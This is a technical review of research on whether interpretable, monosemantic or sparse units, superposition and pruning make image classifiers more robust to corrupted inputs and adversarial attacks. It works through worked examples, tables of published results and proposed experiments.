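The choice of test images is the least likely explanation for the difference. Zhang and colleagues took their common corruptions from the same family of benchmarks as Tiny ImageNet-C and CIFAR10-C, and monosemantic features still did better. The advantage of non-negative features also grew as Gaussian noise became stronger, so mild noise can't account for the difference.

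The units' position in the network is a more promising explanation. The selectivity regularizer acts on every hidden layer, and the mechanism that Leavitt and Morcos propose is partly in the early ones. A sparse autoencoder fitted to the final features can change only how the classifier uses those features, not how noise travels through the earlier layers.

Keeping only the strongest features could improve that last step by filtering out noise. Suppose an image produces feature activities of (3, 0.2, 0.1) and noise raises each by 0.3, to (3.3, 0.5, 0.4). If the code keeps only the largest activity, the clean image becomes (3, 0, 0) and the noisy one (3.3, 0, 0), which removes the noise from two of the three features. The filter fails when noise is strong enough to change which features are largest. Its effect doesn't depend on whether the features are monosemantic.

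This explanation could reconcile the two findings. Class-selective units in early layers might make a network fragile, while sparse features at the end could make its output easier to classify. The explanation fits the sparse autoencoder well but accounts less fully for non-negative contrastive learning. Wang and colleagues, who designed that method, found a similar gain on corrupted images before the projector, where the method adds no constraint. Part of its benefit therefore seems to arise earlier in the network.

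The type of training may also matter. Contrastive learning resembles training for corruption robustness because it uses altered copies of each photograph, typically cropped, recoloured and blurred. Both the ordinary and the non-negative networks were trained this way. If low selectivity helps a supervised network by making it less sensitive to such changes, it may help a contrastive network less. Neither group tested this.

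### Two measures of a specialized unit

The two groups may have changed different properties. Both measures depend on classes, but they treat weak activity differently. Wang and colleagues count a feature as zero only when its absolute value is below 0.00001, so even a faint response counts as activation.

Suppose that a data set has ten equally common classes, and that a unit outputs 1 for every cat and 0.05 for every other image. Its selectivity index is (1 − 0.05)/(1 + 0.05) = 0.90, which is high. But it is active on every image, so only 10% of its activating images show its most common class. Subtracting 0.05 and applying a ReLU removes the faint responses:

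| Unit | Selectivity index | Share of activating images from the most common class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for cats, 0.05 for other images | 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.95 for cats, 0 for other images | 1.00 | 100% |

The share rises tenfold while the selectivity index barely changes. A non-negative constraint can therefore raise the share just by removing weak activity. Leavitt and Morcos's reward instead changes how a unit's average activity is divided among classes, and it can do this while the unit stays active on most images.

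Comparing the ordinary features by selectivity index would also be difficult, because the index is meant for activity that is never negative. If a feature averages 0.5 for its preferred class and −0.4 for the rest, the index is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which is outside its range of 0 to 1. Researchers would need a measure that works for all the networks, such as how accurately someone could identify the preferred class from the unit's activity alone.

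### An experiment to separate the explanations

Both groups used ResNet18, so a combined experiment could use it too and train every network on ImageNet-100. Researchers would vary which layers they constrain, whether training is supervised or contrastive, and whether the constraint rewards selectivity or requires non-negative outputs. The non-negative constraint would apply only to the final features, because ResNet18's hidden layers already end in a ReLU. They would then test all the networks on the same corrupted images, with constraint strengths chosen so that the networks are equally accurate on clean images.

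The main explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Layer | Specialized units hurt in early layers but help in the final features, with either type of training |
| Training | The same constraint in the same layer hurts after supervised training but helps after contrastive training |
| Measure | A selectivity reward hurts but a non-negative constraint helps, even in the same layer and with the same training |
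| Sparsity | A random code with equally few active features helps as much as a monosemantic one |

More than one of the predictions could be true. To find out which are, researchers would have to record, for every network, the selectivity index, the share of activating images from the most common class, and the number of active units.

A selectivity reward needs class labels, which contrastive training does not use, so adding the reward would also give the network extra information. Researchers could instead calculate selectivity from automatically formed clusters of images, and use the same clusters in the supervised networks. They should also include runs in which the reward starts after the first few epochs, since Ranadive and colleagues found that changes to selectivity do the most harm at the very start of training.

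Much of the experiment would need little new code, because the code that Zhang and colleagues released covers the contrastive networks and the noise tests. Wang and colleagues extended the non-negative constraint to supervised learning, so it can be applied to the final features of a supervised network as well as those of a contrastive one.

An easier first step would be to test networks of a kind that Zhang and colleagues have already trained. When they fine-tuned networks on a fifth of the labelled images, the non-negative constraint raised the average share of a feature's activating images that belonged to their most common class from 2.1% to 18.4%. They reported how well their fine-tuned networks learned from small or mislabelled training sets, but not how accurately they classified corrupted test images. If the constraint lowered accuracy on those images, supervised training would become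 a likelier source of the conflict. If it raised accuracy, the next step would be to reward selectivity in the final features and then in earlier layers. Running a PGD attack to completion on the same networks would also give the first direct evidence on whether the non-negative constraint helps against an attacker.

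## Whether storing many concepts in few units causes adversarial examples

The main theoretical reason to expect interpretable units to protect a network from attack is that they would remove the overlap between concepts stored in superposition. The benefit depends on how much of the network's vulnerability comes from this overlap rather than from other causes, such as fragile patterns in the data.

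### How overlap helps an attacker

Suppose a layer represents each concept i with activity aᵢ along a direction vᵢ of length 1. A later layer that reads concept j along its direction gets

reading = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ),

where the sum covers all the other concepts. The first term is the concept's own activity, and the second is interference. Ordinary inputs activate few concepts at once, which keeps interference small. If each overlap is 0.1 and three other concepts are active at strength 1, they add 0.3 to the reading, and a negative bias can remove that much. An attacker can instead activate hundreds of concepts slightly, in a combination that no ordinary input produces.

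Suppose the attacker can change the activities directly, by amounts whose squares add up to at most λ². Without overlap, the best attack spends the whole budget on concept j and moves its reading by λ. If m other concepts each overlap with j by ε, the attacker does better by spending part of the budget on them. The best attack changes each concept in proportion to its effect on the reading, which is 1 for j and ε for each of the others. It moves the reading by

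λ√(1 + mε²).

| Concepts that overlap with j by 0.1 | Movement compared with no overlap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 1.41 |
| 400 | 2.24 |

With 400 overlapping concepts and λ = 1, the attacker changes concept j by 0.45 and each of the others by only 0.045, but the changes to the others together account for 80% of the reading's movement. Overlap can be much more damaging under a different limit. If the attacker could instead change every concept by up to λ, the reading would move 1 + mε times as far as without overlap, which is 3 times for 20 concepts and 41 times for 400.

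When the directions are evenly spread, the squared overlaps of one direction with all of them, including itself, add up to the number of concepts divided by the number of dimensions. The amplification is the square root of that ratio, which is √2.5 ≈ 1.58 for five concepts arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions and √5 ≈ 2.24 for 100 concepts in 20 dimensions.

These factors are small compared with the 111-fold advantage over random noise that an attack on a Tiny ImageNet picture can have even without superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that the effect of overlap can build up from layer to layer. If each of ten layers amplified an attack by a factor of 1.5, the combined factor would be about 58. But that would require a single change to the image to be close to the best attack on every layer, and their experiments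 do not test whether this happens.

### Superposition in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues first tested whether superposition, storing more features than a network has dimensions, causes adversarial examples in small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Attacks could change the input by up to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Gradient descent had trouble finding attacks when features were very rare, because a ReLU that outputs zero gives no gradient, so they calculated the best attack on each output and used the most damaging one. They hesitated to say how much superposition matters in practice, since other theories explain adversarial examples without it.

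Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks, each with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They varied how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. With the kind of attack Elhage and colleagues used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

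Making features rarer also changes the inputs under attack, so this experiment does not fully isolate superposition. Gorton and Lewis expected this change to work against their result, because rarer features leave more ReLUs at zero, which gives an attack fewer routes to the output. They also trained some networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs and compared them with ordinary networks on the same data. This adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. The comparison shows that training for robustness reduces superposition, but not that this reduction made the networks robust.

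Features per dimension did not fully determine vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs, an arrangement in which each feature overlaps with only one other. Adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others.

Adversarial training may not be a practical way to remove superposition altogether. To eliminate it, Elhage and colleagues had to use attacks 80% as large as the input, far larger than those adversarial training normally defends against.

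### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) designed a classification task in which the correct answer is always known. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input linearly into a few dimensions and computes a score for each class from them. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct answer, which is recalculated from the altered input.

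Let W be the matrix that compresses the input, and let wₖ be the direction along which the network reads class k. A change δ to the input raises the score of class k relative to class j by

(wₖ − wⱼ)·Wδ.

For a change of fixed length, this is largest when δ is parallel to Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ). The best attack therefore changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with wₖ − wⱼ, including classes that are neither the correct answer nor the target.

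Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents class 1 as (1, 0) and class 2 as (0, 1). To turn class 1 into class 2, an attacker moves the activity along (−1, 1). If class 3 lies at (0.71, 0.71), its overlap with this movement is zero, so the attack does not change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 lies at (0.71, −0.71), the overlap is −1.41, and the best attack sharply lowers that evidence. Both networks fit three classes into two dimensions, so the number of dimensions alone does not determine how the attack affects class 3.

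Attacks found by PGD closely matched the prediction, with a cosine similarity to the calculated attack of 0.97 for 6 classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where 1 means the same direction and random changes scored 0. This shows that the attacks mostly targeted one competing class, but not that overlap between classes made them possible. In a linear network, the gradient of the difference between two class scores is exactly the calculated direction, whether or not the classes overlap. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, still reached a similarity of 0.55 for 90 classes.

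The better evidence comes from removing the compression. When the layer had one dimension for each class, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues also varied the number of classes in layers of two and five dimensions. Accuracy under attack (in %) was:

| Layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
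|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Five dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

The larger number of wrong answers an attacker can aim for when there are more classes does not explain the pattern. Accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. In another test, the researchers forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, and attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for it.

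Overlaps can also explain why an attack on one network often fools another. Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random seeds and varied how strongly the evidence for different classes was correlated. With no correlation, the networks arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred from one network to the other. Correlating the classes in pairs raised the transfer rate to 33%. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

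Rotating a whole layer does not affect the attack, because it leaves every overlap between concepts unchanged. Perpendicular concepts can lie at an angle to the units, making the units polysemantic without causing any interference. A training method that only aligned those concepts with the units would make the network easier to read but would not protect it from this kind of attack.

### Image classifiers

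In a real image classifier, nobody knows all the concepts in advance, so Stevinson and colleagues studied the directions of the classes in the final layer. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches, and inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how much the change to the image raised or lowered each class score. They compared these effects with those they would expect from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original and target classes, because any successful attack has to change those scores.

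One attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. Across attacks on CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, and 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. On CIFAR-100, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

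These correlations describe the form of the attacks, not how many succeed. Stevinson and colleagues measured success separately on CIFAR-10, with attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 2/255:

| Dimensions for ten classes | Correlation | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 11.5 | 50.2 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 12.9 | 66.5 |
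| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 13.4 | 74.8 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 13.8 | 77.2 |

Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between classes from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 points and fell from 20% to 15% of clean accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues stress that accuracy on corrupted images followed clean accuracy while accuracy under attack did not, so the vulnerability is not simply a loss of capacity. The figures also show that overlap between classes in the final layer is not the main reason these transformers are vulnerable. Overlap in earlier layers might be the main reason, but the experiment does not measure it.

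The high correlation may also come partly from the layer having only two dimensions, which gives an attack little choice of direction. If the classes are spread evenly around a circle, a random movement that raises the target's score relative to the original class would have an average correlation of about 0.64 with the prediction. The measured 0.89 is higher, so the overlaps do seem to shape the attack, but 0.64 is a better baseline than 0 for judging how strongly.

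Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to study earlier layers of ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer with fewer concepts should be easier to reconstruct. They could not think of another explanation.

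Adversarial training may concentrate a layer's activity in fewer directions, which would make the activity easier to compress whether or not concepts overlap. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) found this concentration in GPT-2 Small, and stronger adversarial training increased it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, warns that untested confounds limit what reconstruction error can show about interference.

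Gorton and Lewis also counted active autoencoder features. In the last stage of ResNet18, a PGD attack raised the average 2.8-fold, from 126 to 351. An attack that works through overlapping concepts should have this effect. But the same attack raised the number by only 10% to 40% in earlier stages, and a single-step attack barely changed it in the last stage, from 126 to 128. Attacked images also differ from the images used to train the autoencoders, so some of the extra features may appear because the autoencoders fit attacked images poorly. Testing images with random noise of the same size as the attack would help rule this out.

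### When fewer dimensions help or hurt

A network can have too few dimensions for its concepts even without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with 384 dimensions and different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. Stronger weight decay concentrated the final activity in fewer directions, which they measured by counting the directions needed to capture 95% of the variation (the effective dimension).

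| Weight decay | Effective dimension | Correlation between predicted and measured effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.79 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 0.79 |

The sharpest rise came between effective dimensions of 10 and 9, close to the point where ten class directions can no longer all be perpendicular. A common regularizer can therefore produce the same pattern as a deliberately narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that standard regularization may unintentionally make networks more vulnerable. But the experiment again measured the form of attacks, so it does not show that stronger weight decay made more of them succeed.

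This seems to contradict Leavitt and Morcos, who associated lower dimensionality in early layers with protection from attack. The results may differ because the number of concepts falls in only one case. A transformer that has to recognize ten classes must still represent all ten when it has fewer dimensions, so the classes overlap more. But the early layers of a network trained for selectivity may have fewer dimensions because they represent less besides the class.

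The square-root formula shows how both could be true. A layer with 100 evenly spread concepts in 50 dimensions amplifies an attack by √2 ≈ 1.41. Halving the dimensions raises this to 2 if the layer keeps every concept, but lowers it to 1 if the layer keeps only 25, because each concept can then have its own perpendicular direction. This explanation is untested because neither group counted the concepts in these layers. Leavitt and Morcos's side of the comparison is also uncertain because they used weak attacks.

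### Fragile patterns in the data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) gives an older explanation that does not depend on superposition. It argues that networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the correct class in ordinary images but that a small change can reverse. For example, a faint texture that people can't see might help a network recognize cats. An attacker can then add that texture to a picture of a dog to make the network classify it as a cat.

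One of their experiments supports this account. They altered images so that a network misclassified them, labelled the images with the wrong answers, and trained a new network on them. The new network still classified ordinary images correctly. It could have learned to do so if the alterations contained real but invisible evidence for the wrong class. Gorton and Lewis suggest instead that the alterations activate combinations of overlapping concepts that are useful in themselves. This is possible, but they did not test it.

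The two accounts differ on what makes a pattern fragile. Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of the data, so a network with perpendicular concepts would still be vulnerable if it relied on the faint texture. Stevinson and colleagues think fragility depends on the network. A pattern may be robust if its direction is perpendicular to those that decide the answer and fragile if it overlaps with them. Their artificial task has no hidden fragile patterns, so it shows that superposition alone can make a network vulnerable, though they do not claim that superposition is necessary. The transformers that stayed vulnerable despite little overlap between classes fit Ilyas and colleagues' account at least as well.

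Both causes could operate in the same network. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network abandon fragile features, so it has fewer to store. Elimadi tested this in a toy network with 20 hidden units and 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. An ordinary network kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

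The exact match is due in large part to how Elimadi built the data. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attack budget was a tenth of the average input's length, which depends almost entirely on the strong features. At the highest level of sparsity, an active weak feature had a value of about 0.19 and the attacker had a budget of roughly 0.9, enough to erase or imitate several weak features at once. This made the weak features nearly useless to the network, and they also contributed very little to the training loss. The result supports the proposed sequence under these conditions, but in a real network a fragile feature could be both large and valuable.

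### What adversarial training does to interpretability

Researchers have long observed that adversarial training makes networks easier to interpret. Gorton and Lewis cite *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom et al., 2019) as evidence that neurons in robust networks correspond more often to concepts people understand. The gradients of robust networks also tend to highlight meaningful parts of an image. But adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that robustness and accuracy can conflict.

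Superposition can explain both why robust networks have more interpretable units and why they are less accurate on ordinary images. If a network becomes robust by storing fewer concepts, its units share fewer concepts and are easier to interpret, but the network loses some information that would help on ordinary images. The non-robust-features account also explains both effects. A network that discards predictive patterns people can't see has fewer clues to use, and people can recognize most of the clues that remain.

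Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can either increase or reduce the number of features a network represents. They applied their entropy-based count of effective features to networks trained with PGD attacks of different strengths. On simple tasks with two classes, adversarial training raised the count up to twofold. With ten classes, it often lowered the count, by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the last layers gained up to four times as many.

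Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can add features for defence, while one with little has to drop some. This could explain why Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition in ResNet18, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and leaves much less spare capacity than CIFAR-10. But the two results are hard to compare because one measure is an effective count and the other is a reconstruction error. Bereska and colleagues also pooled clean and attacked inputs when they estimated the trends. If attacks activate extra features, as Gorton and Lewis found, some of the increase may come from the attacks.

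More features need not mean more interference, because the new features could overlap less than the old ones. The gain in interpretability may also have little to do with the number of concepts per unit. A unit that responds only to a texture people can't see is monosemantic, but a person looking at the images that activate it most could not tell what it responds to. If adversarial training replaces the texture with pointed ears, the unit becomes interpretable without becoming more monosemantic. Bereska and colleagues raise a similar possibility and say that settling it would require separate measures of interpretability.

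Elimadi extended the question to a language model by further training two copies of GPT-2 Small on the same billion tokens. One copy was also trained to withstand small changes to its token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its input. Before comparing the copies, Elimadi checked that both could still tell which of two people in a sentence receives something, and both did so with more than 99% accuracy. An attack raised the ordinary model's loss by 1.64 and the robust model's by 0.36.

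The robust model used 26% fewer sparse-autoencoder features at the relevant points in the sentence (1,196 instead of 1,612). Elimadi also looked for the smallest set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks that would reproduce a given share of the model's behaviour:

| Share of behaviour reproduced | Connections, ordinary model | Connections, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
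| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Explaining the robust model almost completely was easier, but explaining it roughly was harder, so fewer features did not always mean a simpler mechanism. The numbers of connections are approximate because Elimadi tested only a limited set of sizes.

The model also became less capable. Its score on a task that asks for a year later than one given in the prompt fell from 0.671 to 0.442, and it fell further the more robust the model became. The experiment showed a benefit for autoencoder features and for tracing connections, but it did not examine individual neurons, so it does not show a benefit for interpretable units.

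### Changing overlap in a full-size network

The experiments on full-size networks either changed robustness and looked for signs of superposition, or changed the width of one layer and looked at the form of attacks. Nobody seems to have directly varied superposition throughout a full-size network and measured how many attacks succeed. Gorton and Lewis say they had no method for doing so. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is still unknown how common the mechanism is in deep networks or whether it is necessary.

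Bereska and colleagues suggest using SoLU to limit superposition and then testing robustness. SoLU's designers found signs that concepts can still pass through its layers at low strength, so researchers would have to check that superposition had fallen. They would also have to separate the effect of reducing superposition from the effect of losing concepts, because a network of fixed width may have to drop concepts to reduce superposition, and this could also remove fragile patterns. Widening the network avoids that loss but adds parameters and compute.

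The final layer would be the easiest place to start, because researchers can calculate exactly how much the classes overlap from its weights. They could take the vision transformers with strong weight decay, add a penalty on overlap between class directions, and count how many correctly classified images the model still classifies correctly under a strong attack. In earlier layers, they would first have to estimate the concepts with sparse autoencoders or a similar method, and errors in those estimates could look like changes in superposition.

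## Whether sparsity penalties make networks harder to fool

If overlapping concepts help an attacker, a network with fewer active units or fewer connections might be harder to fool. Researchers have studied this for reasons that have little to do with interpretability, such as the speed and memory savings that sparse networks can offer. They have mainly penalized activity, kept only the largest activations, or deleted weights. None of these methods requires a unit to stand for one concept. Class selectivity can be seen as sparsity across classes instead of units, and it had opposite effects on robustness to corrupted inputs and robustness to attacks.

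### Penalizing activity

An L1 penalty adds the units' total activity to the training loss. Lowering an activity by 0.1 reduces the penalty by the same amount whether the activity starts at 0.2 or at 5, so training tends to remove weak responses and keep strong ones.

A sparsity penalty could limit an attack by making more ReLU units inactive, since an inactive unit does not respond to small changes. If the unit's input is −0.3, an attacker has to raise it by more than 0.3 before the unit passes anything on. But an attacker can look for a change that activates many inactive units at once, as PGD did in Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18. Training can also lower the penalty without making the network sparser. Halving a layer's activations and doubling the weights applied to them leaves the network's output and its weaknesses unchanged.

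Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, tried the penalty on two small networks that classify handwritten digits. They measured accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, and the average distance an image had to move before the network misclassified it. The first row for each network shows ordinary training:

| Network | Inactive units (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Distance needed |
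|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 45 | 98.20 | 28.6 | 1.32 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 76 | 98.27 | 39.9 | 1.59 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 95 | 97.96 | 21.0 | 1.14 |
| LeNet-5 | 51 | 99.11 | 73.9 | 2.78 |
| LeNet-5 | 97.5 | 99.19 | 77.3 | 3.17 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.6 | 99.10 | 67.4 | 2.08 |

A moderate sparsity penalty made both LeNet-5 and LeNet-300-100 more robust than ordinary training did, but a strong one made them less robust. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would miss the loss of robustness. LeNet-5 was still more robust than its ordinarily trained version with 97.5% of units inactive, while LeNet-300-100 was already less robust at 95%. The experiment used early attacks, so the gains may shrink under stronger ones, and it did not test whether the units became easier to interpret.

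### Keeping the largest activations

A top-k rule keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. It can filter out noise in weakly active units, but an attacker may be able to change which units are kept. With k = 2, activities of (3, 1.01, 1.00) become (3, 1.01, 0). If the third activity rises by 0.02, the result is (3, 0, 1.02), so two of the outputs change by about 1 each.

Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, applied the rule to a vision transformer, keeping at most 128 of the 3,072 hidden neurons in each feed-forward block. They compared it with an ordinary transformer on ImageNet:

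| Test | Ordinary (%) | Top 128 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 74.85 | 74.83 |
| Accuracy after training with 40% random labels | 59.44 | 62.13 |
| Accuracy after training with 80% random labels | 25.35 | 30.80 |
| Accuracy with Gaussian noise | 39.54 | 42.29 |
| Accuracy with impulse noise | 37.37 | 40.07 |
| Accuracy with shot noise | 38.56 | 40.68 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 8.42 | 7.48 |

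Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model that is 90% confident but right only 80% of the time is off by ten percentage points.

The sparse transformer did better than the ordinary one on every test except clean accuracy, where they were almost equal. The limit was fairly mild, because ordinary transformers of this kind already have only about 6.3% of these neurons active on average (roughly 194 of 3,072). The gain with 80% random labels is probably overstated, because the ordinary network's test accuracy began to fall after about 45,000 training steps, and stopping it earlier would have closed part of the gap.

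These results help explain those of Zhang and colleagues, who credited monosemantic features with similar gains. Li and colleagues also found larger gains with heavily mislabelled training data than with noisy images, and their only step towards making neurons monosemantic was to limit how many could be active. This makes it more likely that sparsity was enough to produce Zhang and colleagues' gains. The limit may also have made the neurons more interpretable, but Li and colleagues did not measure this.

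A network can have very sparse activity without any interpretable units. In experiments with transformers trained on images made of random pixels, fewer than 10% of the neurons in every layer were active, even though such images contain no objects or textures for a neuron to detect.

### A defence that hid the gradient

The noise tests did not include an attacker. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, used nearly the same rule to defend against attacks. They replaced every ReLU in a network with a function that keeps a fixed share of each layer's values, 10% in the most robust version. They chose this function because its sudden jumps make the network's gradient useless to an attacker. They expected this to make adversarial examples hard to find, but not to remove them.

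At first the defence seemed to work. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then tested it again with a stronger attack of the same size. Accuracy (in %) on CIFAR-10 was:

| ResNet18 | Clean images | Original attacks | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ordinary training | 92.9 | 0.0 | Not tested |
| k-winners-take-all, ordinary training | 89.3 | 13.1 | 0 |
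| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5 | 43.6 | Not tested |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarial training | 78.9 | 50.7 | 0.16 |

The original attacks failed because of gradient masking. A gradient is the slope of the loss at one exact point. When the loss changes smoothly, that slope shows an attacker how to change the image to increase the loss. The loss of a k-winners-take-all network resembles an irregular staircase, where nearly every point is flat and the slope doesn't show where the stairs lead. Changing an image by less than 0.1% could switch the active units and make the class scores jump. There were still adversarial examples nearby, but the gradient did not lead to them.

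Tramèr and colleagues first ran a standard attack for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original tests. The loss fluctuated sharply, and the attack seemed to succeed only by chance. They then followed the general trend of the loss around each image instead of its slope at a single point, and the defence failed almost completely. In the same paper, they defeated 12 other published defences, most of which had also seemed to withstand attacks designed to break them.

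Gradient masking can harm adversarial training. If it keeps the training procedure from finding damaging images, the network never learns to resist them. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that k-winners-take-all made adversarial training less effective.

Xiao and colleagues had also run a transfer test, using images altered to fool a different network. Their network, with ordinary training, classified 62.6% of these images correctly, but the stronger attack later reduced its accuracy to zero. This illustrates why Leavitt and Morcos's transfer test could not rule out masking.

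Gradient masking cannot explain why top-k networks do better on noisy images, because random noise does not depend on the gradient. But doing better on noisy images is no reason to expect a top-k network to resist adversarial attacks.

### Pruning individual weights

Pruning removes some of the connections an attacker can use, but it can also remove evidence that the network needs. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to ε can move the total by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the Euclidean length of the whole change is limited to ε instead, the attacker can move the total by up to ε times the Euclidean length of the weight vector.

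Take one classifier with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and another with (1, 0, 0, 0). Both weight vectors have length 1. The table shows the smallest attack that cancels the evidence for the correct class when each useful pixel has a value of 1:

| Useful pixels | Weights | Change to each pixel | Length of the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | Four | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| First only | One | 1 | 1 |
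| All four | Four | 1 | 2 |
| All four | One | 1 | 1 |

Pruning weights on useless pixels makes the classifier harder to fool. When all four pixels are useful, pruning does not help against the first kind of attack and makes the second kind twice as easy. Moderate pruning can therefore help if it mostly removes weights that carry little evidence, but extreme pruning can hurt because only useful weights are left to remove.

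Guo and colleagues found this pattern in deep networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Robustness to both kinds of attack rose as they pruned more weights, then fell sharply, sometimes before clean accuracy did. They also tested two heavily pruned networks from earlier work. The one that had lost 98.2% of its weights was more accurate than its dense version under the one-step attack (38.2% against 26.6%), but smaller changes to an image were enough to fool it (1.11 against 1.39). The other had lost 99.1% and was worse than its dense version on both measures.

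The decline at extreme sparsity is better established than the gain at lower sparsity, because it appeared even under these early attacks. The theory provides only limited support for the gain. It shows that an upper bound on a network's sensitivity falls as weights are removed, but it assumes random removal, whereas the experiments removed the smallest weights.

Pruning can also be combined with adversarial training. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) reports that sparsity greatly reduced the gap between robustness on training images and on new ones, while accuracy stayed competitive and training took less compute. Sparsity again seems to act as a regularizer against overfitting.

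### Corrupted images and lost examples

Robustness to corrupted images depends on the method of pruning as well as the amount. In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) compared six methods on CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version, removing between 50% and 95% of the weights. Two traditional methods, which delete small weights during or after training, made networks less robust, especially at high sparsity. Two methods that return to an earlier stage of training after each round of pruning brought moderate gains. The largest gains came from two methods that search a randomly initialized network for a good subset of connections instead of training the weights in the usual way.

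Larger networks could lose more of their weights and still gain robustness with these last two methods. Whether a given percentage of sparsity is moderate or extreme therefore depends on how much spare capacity the network has. Diffenderfer and colleagues evaluated accuracy and robustness but did not evaluate whether units had a clear meaning.

Average accuracy can also hide losses on particular kinds of image. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet at each level of sparsity, using one of the traditional methods. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly relative to the average, and the test images for which the copies' most common answer changed:

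| Weights removed (%) | Accuracy (%) | Classes affected | Images with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30 | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50 | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70 | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90 | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |

In the first rows, removing 30% of the weights caused little detectable loss on particular classes. Testing 1,000 classes at the usual 5% threshold should flag about 50 by chance, and storing the weights at lower precision, which left accuracy at 76.65%, also affected 58 classes and changed the answer for 2,019 images. Removing 90% of the weights clearly harmed particular classes. Accuracy fell by only four points, but the most common answer changed for one image in ten. On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, 90% pruning changed it for 16% of images.

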